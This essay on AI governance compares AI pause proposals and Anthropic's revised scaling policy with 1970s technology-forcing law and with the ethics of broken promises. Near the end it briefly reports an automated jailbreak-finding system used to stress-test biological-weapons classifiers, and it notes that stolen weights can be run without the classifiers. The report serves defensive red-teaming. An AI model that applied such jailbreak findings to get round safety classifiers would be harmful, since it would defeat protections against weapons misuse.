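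The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if developers kept to it throughout the period of fast progress. On these estimates, the 14-day wait would delay automation more than the six-week pretraining delay would, although the wait received less attention. All of these figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

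Even the longer wait is far too short by Lifland's own standard. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, longer than the American lead over China, so success would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China's government was determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. This addresses the worry that a pause might last forever, because it includes a condition for ending the pause. But it seems to be a plan for a country, and a single company can't carry out most of it.

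Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about what the law should limit. Amodei would tie progress to safeguards, while Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgements about which models are too dangerous, because researchers can measure risk only poorly. A cap would avoid some of those disputes, since counting chips is easier than deciding whether a safeguard is good enough. But it would also restrict companies that had met every safety requirement.

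OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers could pass each limit only by showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to commit to the same. They are not offering to stop now, since they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

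They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, an idea that their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, describes it as a possible way to coordinate a slowdown. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then:

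perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A shared number would help companies agree on how advanced their models are, but reinforcement learning can make a model much better at real tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a more dangerous model.

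Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules are necessary so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They use the familiar argument about rivals to support binding everyone, not to excuse going ahead alone. Their position also makes that excuse harder to use, because Anthropic can no longer simply assume that OpenAI would refuse any limit, and OpenAI can't assume this of Anthropic. Both can still point to companies that haven't offered to accept limits.

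Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could do some of the checking, and Amodei wants governments to be able to block training and releases that pose an unacceptable risk. The two companies could start by agreeing on a first limit and giving the same evaluators access to both. Until they do, each can truthfully say it doesn't know whether the other would stop.

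## How has the law treated safety standards that industry said it could not meet?

A government can bind a whole industry without its consent. Companies have often said they can't do what a new safety law requires. Under American law, a company that can't comply sometimes has to stop the activity, and sometimes the government relaxes the rule. Congress took both approaches in 1970, in its laws on clean air and workplace safety.

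Some of these laws contained technology-forcing standards, which are limits stricter than existing technology can meet. Legislators set them hoping that a deadline will make companies invent the technology to comply.

### The 1970 limits on car exhaust

Congress had reasons to doubt what carmakers said they could do. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979) recounts that in March 1964 the companies told California they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices as practical and affordable, three of them catalysts from independent firms. In August the carmakers announced that they could fit their own controls to 1966 models. Five years later the Justice Department sued the four largest manufacturers for conspiring to delay such devices, and they settled.

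The Clean Air Act amendments of 31 December 1970 required cars from the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. Cars had to stay within the new limits of 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile for 50,000 miles, which no manufacturer could yet achieve.

Congress also provided what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the limits for one year, on four conditions:

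1. The suspension was essential to the public interest, or to public health or welfare.
2. The company had made all good-faith efforts to comply.
3. The company had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough to comply in time.
4. Neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor any other information indicated that the technology was available.

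Five manufacturers applied in the spring of 1972. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused them all in May, and four of them went to court.

### Who had to prove what

The judges had results from 500 test cars. Only one had met both limits, and none had been on the road for 50,000 miles. Ruckelshaus had relied on a prediction instead:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor.

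For Ford's cars, Ruckelshaus multiplied emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor of about 0.8, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would pass with 0.24 grams on Ruckelshaus's factor and fail with 0.75 on the Academy's. For General Motors, he calculated how cars without a catalyst would perform with one that other companies, mainly Ford, had tested.

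In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, Leventhal (1973) divided the burden of proof between the car companies and the EPA. The companies had to produce evidence first, because they held the test data. Once their tests showed that cars were failing, the EPA could still rely on a prediction that the companies would meet the standards and refuse to suspend them, but it had to show that its method of prediction was reliable. The court had "grave doubts" about the method's reliability.

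The companies lost some arguments. General Motors argued that "available" meant available at the time of the application. Leventhal rejected this because engineers could keep improving their designs during the two years before production. A company therefore couldn't prove infeasibility just by showing that nobody had built the technology yet. It also couldn't object that buyers would have fewer models and engines to choose from, as long as the industry could meet the basic demand for cars.

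The court set the companies' burden of proof by comparing the harm of wrongly granting a delay with the harm of wrongly refusing one. The Academy expected a one-year delay to add little pollution, because the 1974 models already had to be much cleaner than uncontrolled cars. A wrong refusal could disrupt an industry that supported about one American job in seven. The court therefore required the companies to show only that the technology would more likely than not be unavailable.

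The same reasoning could produce a much stricter test for AI. If a regulator wrongly excused a missing safeguard, thieves might steal a model that helps people make weapons, and nobody could undo the theft a year later. A developer would reply that wrongly refusing an excuse is dangerous too, because less careful rivals would move ahead. The regulator would have to compare the two dangers before deciding how much proof to demand.

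Leventhal also worried that relaxing the limits late would penalize Ford, which seemed to be ahead of General Motors in controlling emissions. An EPA official had suggested that refusing a suspension was the safer mistake, because the agency could always relax the limits later if nobody met them. But by then Ford would have equipped its factories to build cleaner cars that cost more and drove worse, and it would have to compete with companies that hadn't.

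The court gave Ruckelshaus 60 days to reconsider instead of granting the suspension, because he had not yet decided whether the companies had acted in good faith or what the public interest required.

### The deadlines slip

The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) contains Ruckelshaus's second decision, of 11 April. He suspended the limits for a year but replaced them with binding interim limits. Nationally, 1975 cars could emit about half as much as 1974 cars. In California, which accounted for about a tenth of sales, the interim limits were strict enough to require a catalytic converter on every ordinary passenger car. Manufacturers would learn to mass-produce converters for California before fitting them everywhere.

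By then Ruckelshaus thought the technology was probably good enough. Of six General Motors cars that had completed 50,000-mile tests, three had met the limits and two had almost done so. The decisive problem was making some ten million converters in the first year without stopping the assembly lines. He might have discounted warnings about this had they come only from carmakers, but some makers of catalysts and their parts gave the same warning, even though a delay would cost them sales.

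Most 1975 cars had converters. Dexter reports that General Motors fitted them to all its cars, Chrysler to 75%, Ford to 70% and American Motors to a third. But these cars had to meet only the interim limits. Congress delayed the original limits again in 1974 and 1977, and the EPA delayed them in 1975. The hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, five and six years late. Congress also relaxed a planned limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 grams per mile to 1 gram.

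Other companies had shown much earlier that the limits were achievable. In December 1972 the EPA certified that a Honda engine met the original 1975 limits without a converter. In 1976 a Volvo met all three original limits, including the one for nitrogen oxides, in California's tests. According to a fact sheet in the Congressional Record for 1977, several of that year's California models already met the stricter limits proposed for 1979.

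The American carmakers were wrong if they meant that nobody could build a car that met the standard. They had a better case that they couldn't build ten million of them by the autumn of 1974. The law got converters onto most cars within five years, which probably wouldn't have happened without a deadline. But Congress had limited any suspension of that deadline to one year, and a series of extensions followed.

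### "The option of shutting down"

The same Clean Air Act was much harsher on power stations. Each state had to write a plan to bring its air up to national health standards within three years. Missouri's plan limited sulphur dioxide around St Louis, where the Union Electric company ran three coal-fired plants. The company got temporary exemptions, but two had run out by the time the EPA told it in 1974 that it was breaking the limits. Union Electric said that compliance was impossible because low-sulphur coal had become scarce, and the available cleaning equipment was unreliable and would cost more than $500 million to install.

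In *Union Electric Co. v. EPA* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the EPA could not reject a state's plan for being infeasible, and that courts could not overturn the EPA's approval on that ground. A state could choose standards that required industry to develop new technology, and accept that it might lose an industry as a result. A footnote adds that in a literal sense "no plan is infeasible since offending sources always have the option of shutting down". Critics of the infeasibility defence similarly argue that AI developers always have the option of pausing.

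Under the Court's ruling, a plant that couldn't comply might still stay open. The company could ask Missouri for another exemption. The state's governor could ask the EPA for a one-year postponement if the technology didn't exist and the plant was essential to national security or to public health or welfare. The EPA could also set a reasonable timetable for a company that was breaking the limits, taking its good-faith efforts into account. Infeasibility could therefore get a company more time, but it was not a reason to strike down the rule.

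Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the ruling but thought Congress had not foreseen the possible consequences. Cutting off a city's electricity could harm public health more than dirty air would, and Powell expected the government to find some way to keep the plants running. Any rule that requires companies to stop has this serious weakness, because officials may not dare to enforce it against a company that people depend on. Leventhal also thought it obvious that the EPA would never shut down the car industry. This is less of a concern for a pause in AI training, since customers keep the models they already have, but it would be serious if a developer had to withdraw a model that hospitals relied on.

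### Limits that have to be feasible

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires regulators to limit toxic substances in workplaces enough to protect every worker's health "to the extent feasible". Congress included those words partly because Senator Peter Dominick feared that requiring perfect safety could close every business in the country.

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set limits on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease. The industry wanted OSHA to show that the benefits justified the costs, which the agency estimated at $656.5 million. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the industry in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). It held that "feasible" in the statute meant "capable of being done", and that Congress had already put workers' health ahead of cost, unless the cost made protection unachievable.

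Feasibility also limited what workers could demand. OSHA set a limit of 200 micrograms of dust per cubic metre of air for yarn manufacturing. It rejected the industry's proposal of 500, which would have left about a quarter of workers with some form of the disease. It also rejected a union proposal of 100 because the industry lacked the technology to achieve it. Employers had four years to comply and had to provide respirators in the meantime.

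OSHA has to prove that its limits are feasible. According to *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a note in the Harvard Law Review, the agency may require technology that nobody uses yet if someone has conceived it and industry can develop it by the deadline. A limit can be economically feasible even if it ruins a few marginal firms, as long as it doesn't threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure.

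The burden of proof makes OSHA cautious. Its best evidence is what companies already do, so it struggles to demand much more than common industry practice. For example, it proposed a limit of 1 microgram for hexavalent chromium, a metal compound that causes lung cancer, but settled on 5 because many workplaces couldn't reach 1 with ventilation and similar controls. At 5 micrograms, OSHA still expected 10 to 45 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers exposed over a 45-year career.

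A court need not throw out a whole rule when OSHA fails to prove that it is feasible. With OSHA's lead standard, the court suspended only the requirement to meet the exposure limit through engineering and work practices alone, and only in the industries where OSHA had not proved feasibility. It gave OSHA six months to reassess those industries (OSHA, 1981).

### What decides between stopping and relaxing

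| | Car exhaust | Sulphur dioxide in Missouri | Cotton dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges feasibility | The EPA, with advice from the National Academy and review by a court | Mainly the state, when it writes its plan or considers an exemption | OSHA, with review by a court |
| Who has to prove it | The carmaker must show that technology is unavailable; the EPA must defend any prediction to the contrary | The company, if it wants an exemption | OSHA for the industry; an employer that says its own workplace can't comply |
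| What relief is available | One year, with interim limits | Temporary exemptions and postponements | Four years to comply, with respirators meanwhile |
| Which rivals the rule binds | Everyone who sells cars in the United States | Other plants under the same state plan | Other American cotton employers |

Much depends on who has to prove feasibility, because the evidence is often unclear. That favours the company if the regulator has to show that the company can comply, but if the company has to show that it can't, it must open its records, and the rule stands unless the evidence is clear. AI developers know far more than any regulator about their own security and how much it slows them down, which is a good reason to make them produce the evidence.

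A regulator also needs evidence from people who don't gain from a finding of infeasibility. California had this from the independent catalyst firms in 1964, and Ruckelshaus had it from their testimony in 1973. For AI, similar evidence might come from security companies, makers of secure hardware and evaluators with access to a developer's systems. But such witnesses may come under pressure. According to Dexter, officials at the catalyst maker Engelhard said that Chrysler had dropped the firm as a supplier for publicly contradicting Chrysler about what was feasible. Chrysler denied this.

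Temporary relief keeps the original goal in force and gives companies a reason to keep working towards it. The repeated extensions for cars show that this reason weakens if companies come to expect another delay. Interim limits help because they give the public some of the protection even if the deadline moves again.

Whether rivals have to comply affects both fairness and cost. International Harvester asked for a suspension for its own vehicles only, and the court refused, partly because that would have given it an advantage over competitors that made similar trucks. Instead, the court held that the strict limits did not cover any company's light trucks. A rule that binds everyone also greatly weakens the argument that a company must go ahead because its competitors will, although it doesn't apply to competitors abroad that sell nothing in the country.

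### AI law in December 2026

The EU comes closest to requiring a developer to stop. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with making weapons, and to maintain adequate cybersecurity. Companies can show they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in another adequate way.

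A signatory of the Code may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks from that model are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, the signatory must add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding, and if necessary restrict, withhold or recall the model. This rule has no exception for a safeguard that the developer is unable to build. It closely resembles the "safeguard or pause" promise in Anthropic's old policy.

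However, each signatory writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and a developer that can't meet its criteria may be tempted to loosen them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these companies. It can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore challenge a company's claim that a risk is acceptable, which no outside authority could do under a purely voluntary policy.

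California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves much more to the developer. It applies in full to companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, including how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and protect unreleased model weights. They must comply with that framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

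SB 53 doesn't say how good the safeguards must be, and it doesn't require a framework to include a promise to pause. If a framework does promise a pause, the developer breaks the law by not pausing. But the developer may weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The law may encourage companies to promise less, since a modest framework is easier to follow.

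New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Much like California's law, it requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain material changes. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, so the final law relies on disclosure instead.

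Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is mostly outside these rules. In December 2025 the company published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described the older policy as voluntary. California law therefore requires Anthropic to follow the separate framework, but does not directly require it to keep the promises it dropped two months later.

### How a voluntary promise differs

Under the car emissions law, a company that claimed it couldn't comply had to submit its test results to an agency with the power to subpoena more. Anthropic judged the evidence and wrote the new policy itself, without having to prove to anyone outside the company that its promised security was infeasible. The closest equivalent to the National Academy's report was RAND's general study of how to protect model weights.

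Anthropic also gave itself more relief than the carmakers got in 1973. Ruckelshaus gave them one more year and made them cut emissions by about half in the meantime. Anthropic set no date for restoring its old requirement, and most of the security goals that replaced it are not binding.

The car case does give Anthropic one argument. Leventhal thought it better to grant relief early than at the last minute, and Anthropic changed its policy before it had declared any upper threshold met. But the main reason for deciding early was to protect competitors that had already spent money on complying, and Anthropic's promise didn't bind its competitors.

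That also made the promise harder to keep than a law with the same content. A limit on every new car created a market for millions of converters, so outside firms had good reason to develop them. One developer's promise creates a much smaller market for secure AI hardware. But Anthropic chose its own promise, while the carmakers never agreed to Congress's limits and said from the start that they couldn't meet them in time.

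## What does a developer owe if it made a promise it could not keep?

In the 1970s, the American carmakers could get extra time only if they proved they had made every good-faith effort to comply. No agency asked Anthropic for such proof, but good faith matters for a voluntary promise too, because inability is a weaker excuse if the promisor caused it or should have foreseen it.

### How fault changes the excuse

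Suppose a coach firm promises to take a choir to a concert in a mountain village, and on the day it can't.

| What happened | Does the firm have an excuse? | What it owes the choir |
|---|---|---|
| A landslide blocked the only road that morning | Yes | A quick phone call, a refund, and help finding another way there |
| The road closes every winter, and the firm never checked | A weak one: it meant to go, but it took the booking carelessly | All of that, and something for what the choir lost by believing it |
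| The firm knew the road would probably be closed, and said nothing | Hardly any: it misled the choir from the start | All of that, and an admission of what it knew |
| The firm sent its only coach to a customer who paid more | None: it could have gone | The same as if it had simply refused to go |

Courts have made similar distinctions. In *Taylor v. Caldwell* (1863), English judges released a music hall's owners from an agreement to hire it out for four concerts, because the hall had burned down beforehand and nobody was to blame. In *Maritime National Fish v. Ocean Trawlers* (1935), by contrast, a Canadian company had hired a trawler that it couldn't use without a licence. It applied for licences for five boats, got three, and gave them all to other boats. The judges ruled that it still had to pay for the hired trawler, because it had chosen which boats would go without a licence.

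AI developers make similar choices about engineers and computers. Nobody expects a company to put all its engineers on one safeguard, but it can't count engineers it assigned to building better models as having been unavailable.

A firm that foresees trouble can avoid most of the fault by saying so. If the firm had told the choir that the road might be closed, and that nobody would travel if it was, the choir could have decided whether to take the chance.

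### What Anthropic knew

Anthropic's best claim to have met an unforeseen obstacle is that politics changed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that responsible scaling policies appeared when hopes for regulation were near their peak. Leading researchers had just begun to warn of catastrophe, and a British summit on AI safety and an American executive order soon followed. Anyone who extrapolated from 2023 would have expected far more regulation by 2026. Still, a promise meant to last for years should allow for a change of government. Anthropic's did, because it required the company to pause whether or not governments helped.

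It is harder to say that nobody foresaw the security problem. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, commented on Karnofsky's essay that he had repeatedly told Anthropic's staff that security against state hackers was unachievable. He predicted that the company would change the requirement before it had to meet it. By his account, nearly all of them dismissed this, and many told him to defer to Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of security. They said that Clinton thought the company was on track, and that the company was ready to pause if it fell short.

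This is Habryka's recollection, though he names another researcher who he thinks can confirm how often he complained. He argues that anyone in computer security would have known that large projects rarely keep determined states out. RAND had also published its study a year before Anthropic called its safeguards achievable in May 2025. On this evidence, Anthropic was at least careless about whether it could deliver the security it had promised.

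In 2023, Karnofsky already considered state-proof security "robustly unachievable" on short timelines. He supported the goal anyway, partly because he assumed that companies knew better than he did what they could achieve and would object to anything they couldn't. That was a reasonable assumption for an outside adviser. But if the companies trusted the people who had designed the idea, nobody had really checked whether the goal was achievable.

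His position changed when he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, with the policy as his main job. One adviser's doubts don't prove that the company expected to fail. But Anthropic later said it had always thought that some of the higher safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. That would make it like the coach firm that kept quiet about the road, except that Anthropic had publicly promised to pause if the safeguards weren't in place. The commitment to pause made it honest to promise security that Anthropic might never achieve. Once Anthropic removed that commitment, the people who had trusted the promise were left with a safeguard that the company had doubted from the beginning.

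Anthropic's own honest misjudgement about priorities also contributed to its inability to keep the promise. Karnofsky says the old policy never made staff sacrifice all their other objectives for its safety goals, and he doesn't wish it had. He worries that the company concentrated on a few prominent measures to protect its model weights and neglected duller improvements that would have made it safer in general.

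Anthropic was also partly responsible for the deadline. It needed the security in place by the time its own models reached a threshold, and it was bringing that date closer by working hard to make them more capable. Rivals gave Anthropic a reason to hurry, but they didn't decide when its models would reach that threshold.

The record suggests that Anthropic was somewhat careless about what was achievable, wasn't candid enough about doubts inside the company, and brought the deadline closer. That doesn't fit a blameless accident, but it doesn't show that Anthropic made the promise in bad faith.

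### Who could rely on the promise, and for what?

Anthropic responds to complaints that it broke a promise by saying the policy was always open to revision. Karnofsky thought of the original as a first version and expected it to change almost beyond recognition, as other projects he has worked on did. He says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious policy if he had expected people to see any loosening as dishonourable.

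Habryka says Anthropic employees gave him a different impression, telling him more than a dozen times that the Responsible Scaling Policy bound the company. Many of these conversations began when he complained that Anthropic had broken an earlier assurance not to push AI capabilities forward. The employees disputed that Anthropic had ever given that assurance, but said the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. He says none of them told him that it applied only if other companies adopted something similar.

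One of those employees was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Someone had claimed in an online discussion that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, and Hubinger replied that it did. In 2026 he defended that reply, saying that the conditions were "very clear, right in the text". He had been describing what the policy said, not predicting that it would never change. He added that he had always told people the value of such policies depended on governments turning them into law, which he now thought extremely unlikely.

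Habryka answered by comparing the situation to a change in a privacy policy. Suppose a LessWrong user asks whether the site might share private messages with third parties, and Habryka points to a policy that forbids it. A week later, he amends the policy under a clause that lets him do so, then shares the messages. He could hardly claim that he had only been describing the old policy.

Hubinger was right about the text, but Habryka's argument is stronger. Someone who asks when a company will *actually* pause wants to know what it will do. A full answer would have included the company's ability to change the conditions before they applied.

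A remark by one employee doesn't bind a company, but when many employees say the same thing and the company doesn't correct them, outsiders have good reason to believe it. GovAI concluded that Anthropic gave the impression that its pause commitment was binding and failed to correct that impression, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible. On Scanlon's account of promising, a company that lets people keep a false expectation must at least take reasonable steps to protect them from serious loss.

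Karnofsky is surprised that critics have given so few specifics about who relied on the policy and how, but he thinks there is probably some truth in their complaints. One commenter says people chose careers because of the commitment. Habryka describes people who thought it vital for America to beat China to powerful AI. When he objected that China would steal the weights, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. He believes some of them would have chosen a different strategy if they had known how unlikely Anthropic was to do so.

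Another commenter had often discussed high-grade security with people in funding, government and policy research about a year earlier, and had never heard any of them mention Anthropic's policy. Habryka replied that he meant people outside computer security. He also estimates that about 60% of the talent and money in AI safety went into conditional commitments and the tests that supported them. Karnofsky and others think that estimate is much too high. The reliance was probably real but narrower than the critics suggest, and it is hard to trace to Anthropic's promise alone.

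Anthropic had warned that some safeguards might need breakthroughs, so it was never reasonable to count on the company to achieve security that could withstand state attackers. But people could reasonably expect it not to go ahead without that security, because it had said so in its policy and its staff had said the same. From October 2024, careful readers would have allowed for the broader escape clause, which applied if rivals were careless. They could still expect Anthropic to say so if it used the clause, and to warn them if it was considering removing the commitment altogether.

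The people who believed Anthropic's promise have the strongest complaint. Habryka's account of what staff said is useful, but he expected the change and so was not misled. GovAI's researchers had also thought a pause was unlikely.

### What the developer still owes

The legal philosopher John Gardner argued in *What Is Tort Law For?* (2011) that the reasons behind a duty don't disappear when someone fails to perform it. They become reasons to do the next best thing. If a developer promised a safeguard in order to protect the public and reassure the people who relied on it, both purposes still matter once the safeguard is out of reach. They support at least five remaining duties:

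1. Give notice as soon as failure looks likely, without waiting until it is certain.
2. Say plainly what is missing and how much danger that leaves.
3. Provide the best substitute available.
4. Help to obtain what is missing, for example by asking governments for it.
5. Make up, as far as possible, for what people lost by relying on the promise.

A blameless developer still has the first four duties, just as the coach firm still has to phone the choir after a landslide. The duty to make up for losses depends more on fault, so a developer that was careless or kept its doubts to itself owes more than one that had bad luck.

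### Why the closest substitute may not be the safest

The substitute closest to the original promise may not be the best one. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if the best outcome requires several conditions and one of them is unattainable, satisfying all the others is generally no longer best. In a common textbook example, breaking up a monopoly that pollutes a river would make the market more competitive, but the new competitors might produce more and pollute more, leaving society worse off overall.

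A small model shows how this applies to AI. Let W(x, y) measure how safe the world is, where x is the strength of a developer's security and y is the capability of the model it trains. More capability can increase safety up to a point, because a better model can help with safety research. If the developer could choose both freely, it would look for the point where no small change in either would help:

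∂W/∂x = 0 and ∂W/∂y = 0.

Now suppose that security can't rise above some lower level, x̄. The developer should then choose y so that ∂W(x̄, y)/∂y = 0. That gives the same y as before only if the effect of extra capability doesn't depend on security. It clearly does, because a more capable model does more harm in the hands of a thief. The best y changes with x at the rate

dy/dx = −W_xy / W_yy,

where the subscripts mark second derivatives. W_yy is negative near a maximum, and W_xy is positive if better security makes extra capability less dangerous. The rate is therefore positive, so a developer with weaker security should train a less capable model.

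The numbers in this example are invented, and one point is again one percentage point of the chance of a global catastrophe. Suppose a new model would remove 2 points through safety research but would add 20 points if a hostile state stole it. Theft of the old model would add 4 points. The chance of theft is 2% with the promised security and 30% with the best security available.

| Plan | Calculation | Change in risk |
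|---|---|---|
| Promised security, new model | 2% × 20 − 2 | −1.6 |
| Promised security, old model only | 2% × 4 | +0.08 |
| Best available security, new model | 30% × 20 − 2 | +4 |
| Best available security, old model only | 30% × 4 | +1.2 |

If the developer can provide the promised security, it should build the new model. If it can't, the option closest to its original plan is to build the model anyway with the best security available, but this is the most dangerous option in the table. Giving up the new model departs further from the plan but leaves the world safer.

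The same reasoning can count against pausing alone. Even if it would be best for all developers to pause together, stopping isn't necessarily right for one developer when the others won't. If stopping led rivals to add another 3 points of risk, the risk of keeping only the old model would rise from 1.2 to 4.2, slightly higher than the risk of going ahead. The theory doesn't settle whether to pause, but it shows that a developer can't defend a substitute solely by how much of the old policy it kept.

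### Notice and candour in 2026

Anthropic changed its policy about eight and a half months before it declared the AI research threshold met, which was decent notice before the old promise would have applied. But the notice came late given that Karnofsky, who had responsibility for the policy, had been pushing for the change since February 2025. He himself wishes it had happened "a lot faster". He explains that revising the policy was slow and difficult, but Anthropic could have warned people before it had a finished replacement. If it had said in the spring of 2025 that it doubted it could achieve state-proof security in time, employees and outsiders would have had a chance to object before the decision.

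The duty to warn also covers risks that a developer discovers later. A commenter asked whether Anthropic would tell the public if the risks turned out to be much worse than it had thought. An employee, speaking personally, replied that he expected so, unless the evidence would speed up rivals or help people misuse AI. He thought at least a dozen colleagues would resign and blow the whistle if the company hid such evidence to avoid regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic also expanded its channels for staff to report violations of the policy, but these cover only the current version, which makes fewer promises than the previous one.

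Anthropic states its shortfalls mainly in its Risk Reports, which it now publishes every three to six months. The first, issued under version 3, assesses how much catastrophic risk Anthropic's systems pose, given their capabilities and the protections around them. The reports cover all the company's public models and any internal ones it thinks add significant risk, and they explain why it decided to continue. In March, GovAI knew of no other leading developer that did this in a structured way.

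thezvi objects that Anthropic now promises only to make a good argument, and that "they decide what is a good argument". That is a fair description of the basic arrangement. GovAI similarly says that the company is grading its own homework. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, writes that the company owes the public "an honest accounting". The August Risk Report met that standard when it admitted that Anthropic's security couldn't stop the most sophisticated attackers. It did less well on the pace of research, where the public version was more reassuring than the private figures.

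Outside review is the best remedy for this. Version 3.0 required it only for extremely capable models, and only if Anthropic had heavily redacted the report. Karnofsky explains that a reviewer could unfairly do the company great damage, because Anthropic can't easily dispute confidential details in public. Impartial reviewers are also scarce, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety and may become important donors to the nonprofits that could do the reviews.

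Anthropic went further than it had to. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers. In November, METR published its disagreement with part of the August report. This improves on the old policy, although the public can only learn from a review how easy the weights are to steal, and the review doesn't make them more secure.

### What the Roadmap put in place of the promise

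The closest thing to a replacement for the promised safeguards is the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Besides the security research, which Anthropic largely completed in the autumn, it has contained these goals:

| Goal | Target date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Study how keeping customers' data for longer could help to detect misuse | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March. Anthropic then started a larger project but declined to set a dated goal for it |
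| Publish a policy roadmap for governments | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic recorded it as complete on 8 July |
| Check training data and models against Claude's "constitution", which sets out how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
| Find ways around its own safeguards better than outside testers can | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
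| Keep central records of all critical AI development and search them with AI | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Make most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due |

The most impressive result is an automated system that finds jailbreaks. Anthropic built it to compete with the outside testers it had paid to get past its biological weapons classifiers, and compared the two on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other, and it took a day or two instead of weeks or months. Finding jailbreaks this way helps protect the public from misuse, but it doesn't replace security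 against theft, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers.

The retired goal had a more mixed outcome. Anthropic kept the constitution up to date and tested its models against it. It also challenged its own arguments about alignment, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It stopped its routine check of training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, which is a good reason to stop. But the Roadmap now has no dated goal devoted to alignment, just as Anthropic says its AI is greatly accelerating research.

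Anthropic had expected to finish most of its original goals by the time its models could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. When it declared in November that its models had reached this threshold, it had completed the security research, the tests of its safeguards and the policy roadmap, but not the central records or the automated investigations. It had thought the models might reach the threshold in early 2027, so these goals were unfinished partly because the models got there sooner.

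The Roadmap does correct one fault in the old promise, which didn't state how confident Anthropic was of keeping it. Anthropic now keeps an archive of former goals that records their original wording, their dates and its confidence of meeting them. It was "highly confident" that it could finish the study of customers' data, but only moderately confident about the tests of its safeguards. If the old policy had given the same kind of estimate for security against state attackers, fewer people would have misjudged the promise.

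GovAI suggested ways to strengthen the substitute without adding much burden. Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for the Roadmap's goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a set capability level. A company can keep promises like these whatever its rivals do. They would also make the company less likely to miss a goal because it had moved staff to other work.

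### Help and repair

In its recommendations to the industry, Anthropic tells governments and other companies what it thinks safety requires. GovAI counted 11 other companies that had adopted similar frameworks, so other developers pay attention to what Anthropic publishes. One commenter doubted that the recommendations would have much effect while Anthropic doesn't follow them itself, and compared this to a non-vegan preaching veganism. Karnofsky thinks regulators might conclude either that the recommendations are empty talk or that companies can't keep the risks low without regulation. He considers both conclusions mostly true and writes that "we can't leave this up to the companies".

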